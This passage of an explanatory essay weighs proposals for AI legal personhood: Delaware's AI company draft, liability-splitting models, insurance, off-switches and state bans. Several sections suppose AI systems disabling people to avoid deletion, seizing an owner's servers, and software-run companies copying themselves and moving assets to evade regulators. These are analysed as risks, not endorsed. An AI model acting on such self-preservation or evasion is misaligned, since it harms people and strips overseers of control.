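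Both have an interest in the plan. Norm Ai leads the partnership that is developing it, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a state commission that fees from a new type of company would be a "huge benefit" to Delaware, which already gets about a third of its revenue from company taxes and fees. Their argument still has some merit for people harmed by an agent whose operator is hard to identify, but it doesn't help the mother, because the city is already a clear defendant.

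Supporters also say that personhood would make contracts with AI agents more reliable, because a customer could enforce a contract against the agent that made it. Existing law can usually provide that reliability by holding the agent's user to the contract. Under a model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it.

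It is harder to decide what the program "knew". In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a faulty trading platform exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side knew of the mistake, Singapore's highest court looked at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the software. The Delaware draft's simpler test presumes that an AI agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its acts and knew whatever it could derive from its training. This presumption would help a victim of fraud, but legislators could apply it to any company that uses AI, without creating a new kind of company.

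Argentina's government sent its own bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. President Javier Milei's office, Presidencia de la Nación, says an AI company would be subject to the law like any other company. The Next Web (2026) reports that even the most autonomous version of the "non-human corporation" would need a human representative to sign documents and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. Those requirements would protect creditors more than the company's new legal form would.

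### Giving AI systems something to lose

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein support some AI rights for a different reason, to prevent violence. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they consider future systems that match human abilities and pursue their own long-term goals, which may conflict with people's. People could delete such a system at any time, so it has a reason to disable them first. People can foresee this, so they have a reason to strike early. Each side may attack even though both would prefer peace.

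In their view, existing law makes the problem worse because it treats the system as property, so the system can't hold people to their promises. They propose letting such systems make contracts, own property and bring claims in court. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) compares these rights to a company's economic rights.

Suppose an AI system could gain 100 by seizing its owner's servers, or earn 3 a month by selling its work. Selling would bring in 108 over three years, so it is the better choice if a court will protect the system's earnings. If anyone can take those earnings away, the system has much less reason to sell its work instead of seizing the servers.

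The argument is clever, but it depends heavily on how powerful the system is. A system that could seize everything people own would be unlikely to settle for 3 a month. As it became more capable, it would also need less from people, and it could use its savings to buy more computers. Property rights might therefore keep the peace while neither side could easily win, but become dangerous later. Salib and Goldstein's case also doesn't apply to software without goals of its own, such as the benefits system.

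### A person with no money

In 2017 Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, published the best-known case against making AI systems legal persons. They accepted that lawmakers could do it, but saw no moral need to, and warned that people would use AI persons to avoid liability. A company could hand its riskiest work to an AI person with almost no assets, and anyone harmed could then win in court but collect nothing.

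Legal personhood has already shielded an organization's members from its debts in a case that did not involve AI. In 1985 the International Tin Council, through which governments supported the price of tin, ran out of money while owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the member governments did not have to pay, because the council was a separate legal person. The creditors then had to settle for part of what they were owed.

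Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, similarly compare rights for robots to rights for corporations, and expect robot rights to protect companies from accountability. The Delaware bill is partly intended to provide such protection. Its main drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield was the incentive for taking part. The corporate lawyer John Jenkins asks why anybody would want such a shield and, in *Alternative Entities* (2026), draws a comparison with Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

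Supporters can reply that ordinary companies have the same shield, and that society benefits because people invest more readily when they can lose only what they put in. The strength of this comparison depends on how AI companies differ from ordinary ones, and an economic model suggests that they differ quite a lot.

### Splitting one firm into a hundred

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank studies who bears the cost when an AI system that is a legal person causes harm. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) sets out his main conclusions. The problem arises because a new AI entity costs almost nothing to create. A firm that wanted 100 human-run subsidiaries would have to find managers for them, but a firm using AI can copy the same software 100 times.

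Take a firm with 1,000,000 that causes a harm of 1,000,000. The victim can recover everything. If the owner divides the firm into n entities with equal shares of its money, a victim of one of them recovers at most

1,000,000 / n

If an owner splits 1,000,000 equally among 100 entities and one of them causes a loss of 1,000,000, the injured party can recover only 10,000 from that entity, or 1% of the loss. The owner keeps the other 990,000 in the 99 entities that did not cause the loss.

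Splitting the firm also weakens the owner's reason to take care. Suppose the firm's software has a 1% chance each year of causing this harm, and a safety test costing 2,000 would halve the risk. The test prevents 5,000 of expected harm, so an undivided firm should buy it. After the split, the owner stands to lose only 10,000. The test then saves the owner 0.5% of that, or 50, so the owner does better by skipping it.

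A capital rule doesn't easily stop this. If the required amount depends on the size of each entity's business, 100 small entities will all meet it. A flat minimum of 1,000,000 each would cover harms up to that size but keep most small businesses out.

Taxi owners were using companies to limit their liability long before AI. When a New York taxi hit a pedestrian, John Walkovszky, its owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two taxis and the minimum insurance of $10,000. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), New York's highest court dismissed the claim against the owner as Walkovszky had first pleaded it. The judges said legislators should raise the required insurance if it was too low.

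Zucca also worries that many entities may run on the same model. If a defect makes all 100 entities cause a loss of 100,000 each, the losses total 10,000,000, but the entities have only 1,000,000 between them. This could realistically happen with the benefits software, which would misread old job records in every city that bought it.

In Zucca's analysis, the model's developer could do most to prevent such a failure, but under current rules it bears only a small fraction of the harm. He compares it to a bank that bundles loans and sells them to investors. Financial rules make the bank keep at least 5% of the risk so that it still has a reason to care whether borrowers repay. In the example, 5% of the 9,000,000 that the entities can't pay would be 450,000. Zucca concludes that the developer would have to bear nearly all of the 9,000,000 to have the right incentive. If nobody can observe its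 safety work, it should bear the full harm its defects cause.

### Insurance and liable owners

The obvious repairs are to make every AI entity carry insurance, or to make its owner pay what it can't. For the entities in the example, the results look like this:

| Arrangement | Victim of one harm of 1,000,000 recovers | Victims of a shared defect costing 10,000,000 recover |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with 1,000,000 | 100% | 10% |
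| 100 entities with 10,000 each | 1% | 10% |
| 100 entities, each insured for 1,000,000 | 100% | 100%, if the insurer can pay |
| 100 entities, with an owner who must pay the rest but has no other money | 100% | 10% |
| 100 entities, with a developer liable for defects | 100%, if a defect caused the harm | 100%, if the developer has the money |

Insurance works well for a single harm. It can also restore the incentive to take care, because an insurer can offer a lower premium to owners who buy the 2,000 test. That incentive disappears if the insurer can't tell who has done the test.

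A shared defect is much harder to insure against. Suppose each of the 100 entities has a 1% chance a year of causing a loss of 100,000. If their failures are unrelated, an insurer with 400,000 could pay every claim in about 99.7% of years. That meets a common regulatory standard, which requires enough money for 99.5% of years. If there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a defect makes all 100 fail at once, the insurer still meets the standard with the same 400,000, but victims would get only 4% of their losses in the year of the defect. Zucca warns that capital rules of this type can provide almost no reward for preventing rare, shared failures.

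Making the owner pay would recover the 990,000 held by the other entities. This fails if the owner is also an empty company, so the law would have to follow the chain of ownership until it reached someone with assets. Making owners liable would also remove much of the reason to form an AI company. A compromise is to keep limited liability for debts to lenders and customers, who can check an entity's finances before dealing with it, and drop it for claims by outsiders. The law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed something close to this for all companies in 1991.

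Delaware's draft seems unclear about how much an owner should pay. The owner generally isn't liable for an AIC's debts, except in cases of fraud, wilful lawbreaking or letting it work outside its stated purpose. But the owner must add money whenever it is needed to keep the AIC's assets above its liabilities, and a creditor can enforce this duty. If a court ordered an AIC to pay 1,000,000 that it didn't have, the victim could argue that the owner must supply it, while the owner would cite the clause that rules out liability "by way of contribution or otherwise". Victims might fare much better under the first reading, so legislators should say which they mean.

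Zucca would allow limited liability if the law added up the liabilities of all entities under common control and made developers pay for defects and hold money for that purpose. These conditions are sensible, but none of them requires the AI system to be a legal person. The law makes car owners buy insurance and pay for damage without letting cars own property. If legislators adopted Zucca's conditions without making AI systems legal persons, victims would be at least as well off.

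### Companies that copy themselves

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, object to both kinds of personhood. They argue that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they did have would not be the lasting, unified kind that justifies human rights, because frontier systems work more like swarms than individuals.

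Their more practical worry is the machine corporation, a company run by software. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) summarises a scenario in which thousands of these companies register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group challenges the regulator in court, moves the money to sister companies and creates new ones to hold it. Nobody can go to prison, so each company breaks the law whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. This is the splitting Zucca describes, but without an owner, and his remedy of adding up liabilities under common control would be difficult to apply if no one could show who controlled the group.

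Hoel and Aguirre also fear that small grants of rights will grow. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) notes that if AI systems could vote, copies would soon outnumber people, and that companies can already spend money to influence elections. AI systems seem unlikely to get the vote, because companies have existed for centuries without it. Political spending is a more immediate danger. Delaware can decide whether an AIC may own property, but it can't decide how the US Constitution protects companies, and in 2010 the Supreme Court ruled that companies may spend freely on political speech. A court might treat an AIC differently because there are no people speaking through it. Until a court did, an AIC could have more rights than the legislature intended.

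They recommend that every company have at least one identifiable person who has real control over it and is responsible for what it does. They also propose a national registry that ties each AI agent to a human supervisor, and a ban on AI reasoning that people can't read. These proposals would help victims more directly than personhood would. They admit they haven't solved the problem that someone might be paid to act as the responsible person and serve as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they didn't control.

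### Rights and the off-switch

Several well-known figures, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman, fear that it would be illegal to switch off an AI system with rights. Alexander and Simon reply that this confuses an off-switch with a kill-switch. A kill-switch destroys the system, while an off-switch pauses it and keeps a complete copy of its state so it can later resume from the same point.

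One argument for requiring off-switches in AI systems relies on ordinary human rights law. It starts from the assumption that an AI system recognised as a natural person would have a right to continue existing, much as people have a right to life. Pausing the system would leave that right intact and limit only its liberty. States already limit people's liberty for public safety, through quarantine, detention before trial and compulsory psychiatric treatment, if they follow a fair procedure. A pause may even be milder than detention, since a prisoner lives through the lost time. The law could therefore require an off-switch in every such system, and regular reviews of whether a paused system could safely be turned back on.

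This is a good answer to the claim that rights and off-switches are incompatible. But if a review could only extend the pause, the pause would amount to deletion, so a court would sometimes have to order a system switched back on despite its owner's fears. A hearing also takes time, so officials might need emergency powers to act first and justify it afterwards, as they can in an epidemic, but this would work only if they could reach every running copy.

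Alexander and Simon think the state's power to dissolve AI-run companies already solves the problem for those companies. Hoel and Aguirre's scenario shows that this may not be enough, because dissolving a company ends its right to own property and sign contracts, but the software can go on running and work for the next company. Delaware's draft partly deals with this by requiring applicants to show that they can terminate the agent itself, but a company registered on a distant island would not have had to show this.

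### What the state bans change

While Delaware considers AI companies, other American states have been ruling out legal personhood for AI. Since 2022, legislators in twelve states have introduced bills that deny AI personhood, declare that it isn't conscious or make a related change, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Their motives include religious beliefs and keeping people accountable for harm. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* counts four such bills that have become law.

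| State | Position | Effect on who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024), Tennessee (2026) | Law: AI can't be a legal person | None for now, because people and companies already answer. It stops anyone from naming the AI system as the liable party instead |
| Oklahoma | The House passed a similar bill by 94 to 2 in March 2026 | The same, if it becomes law |
| Missouri, Ohio, Wisconsin | Bills: AI is "non-sentient" and can't own property, hold corporate office or bear responsibility for harm | Blame must fall on a person or organisation, and software couldn't formally be a company's officer |
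| Kentucky | Proposal of September 2026: AI isn't a person and can't shield anyone from criminal liability | A defendant couldn't escape a charge merely because AI carried out the crime |

Cody Maynard, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill to prohibit AI personhood, has said he wants to ensure that "companies can't shift off any accidents onto the AI", for instance after a self-driving car crash (Kiowa County Press, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*). Under a ban, the company couldn't tell the victim to sue the car, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care and that nobody was at fault. California's AB 316, which doesn't mention personhood, goes further by removing the defence that the AI acted on its own.

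The bans also do little about companies run by software because, as Markovic points out, such a company is an ordinary legal person with an AI system in charge. The Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin bills would do more because they would bar AI systems from holding corporate office. But American courts normally use the law of the state where a company was formed to decide who can manage it, so an Ohio ban might not stop a Delaware AIC from doing business in Ohio.

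The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises the laws for permanently closing the question while research on AI minds continues. The criticism is fair where legislators declare that AI can't be conscious, since a vote can't settle a scientific question. It is less convincing on legal personhood, because a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, and granting a status later is much easier than taking it away from companies that already depend on it.

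Kentucky's proposal deals with crime. Democratic state representative Adrielle Camuel announced it in September (James 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility* (Buczek 2026) describes its aim as ensuring that people can't avoid responsibility for a crime just because they used AI to commit it. Someone who tells an agent to empty a stranger's bank account is probably guilty already, just as if he had used any other tool. The harder case is a man who asks an agent to make him money and doesn't ask how. If the agent steals it, a rule that using AI doesn't excuse a crime would not by itself be enough to convict him, because the prosecutor would usually still have to prove a guilty state of mind.
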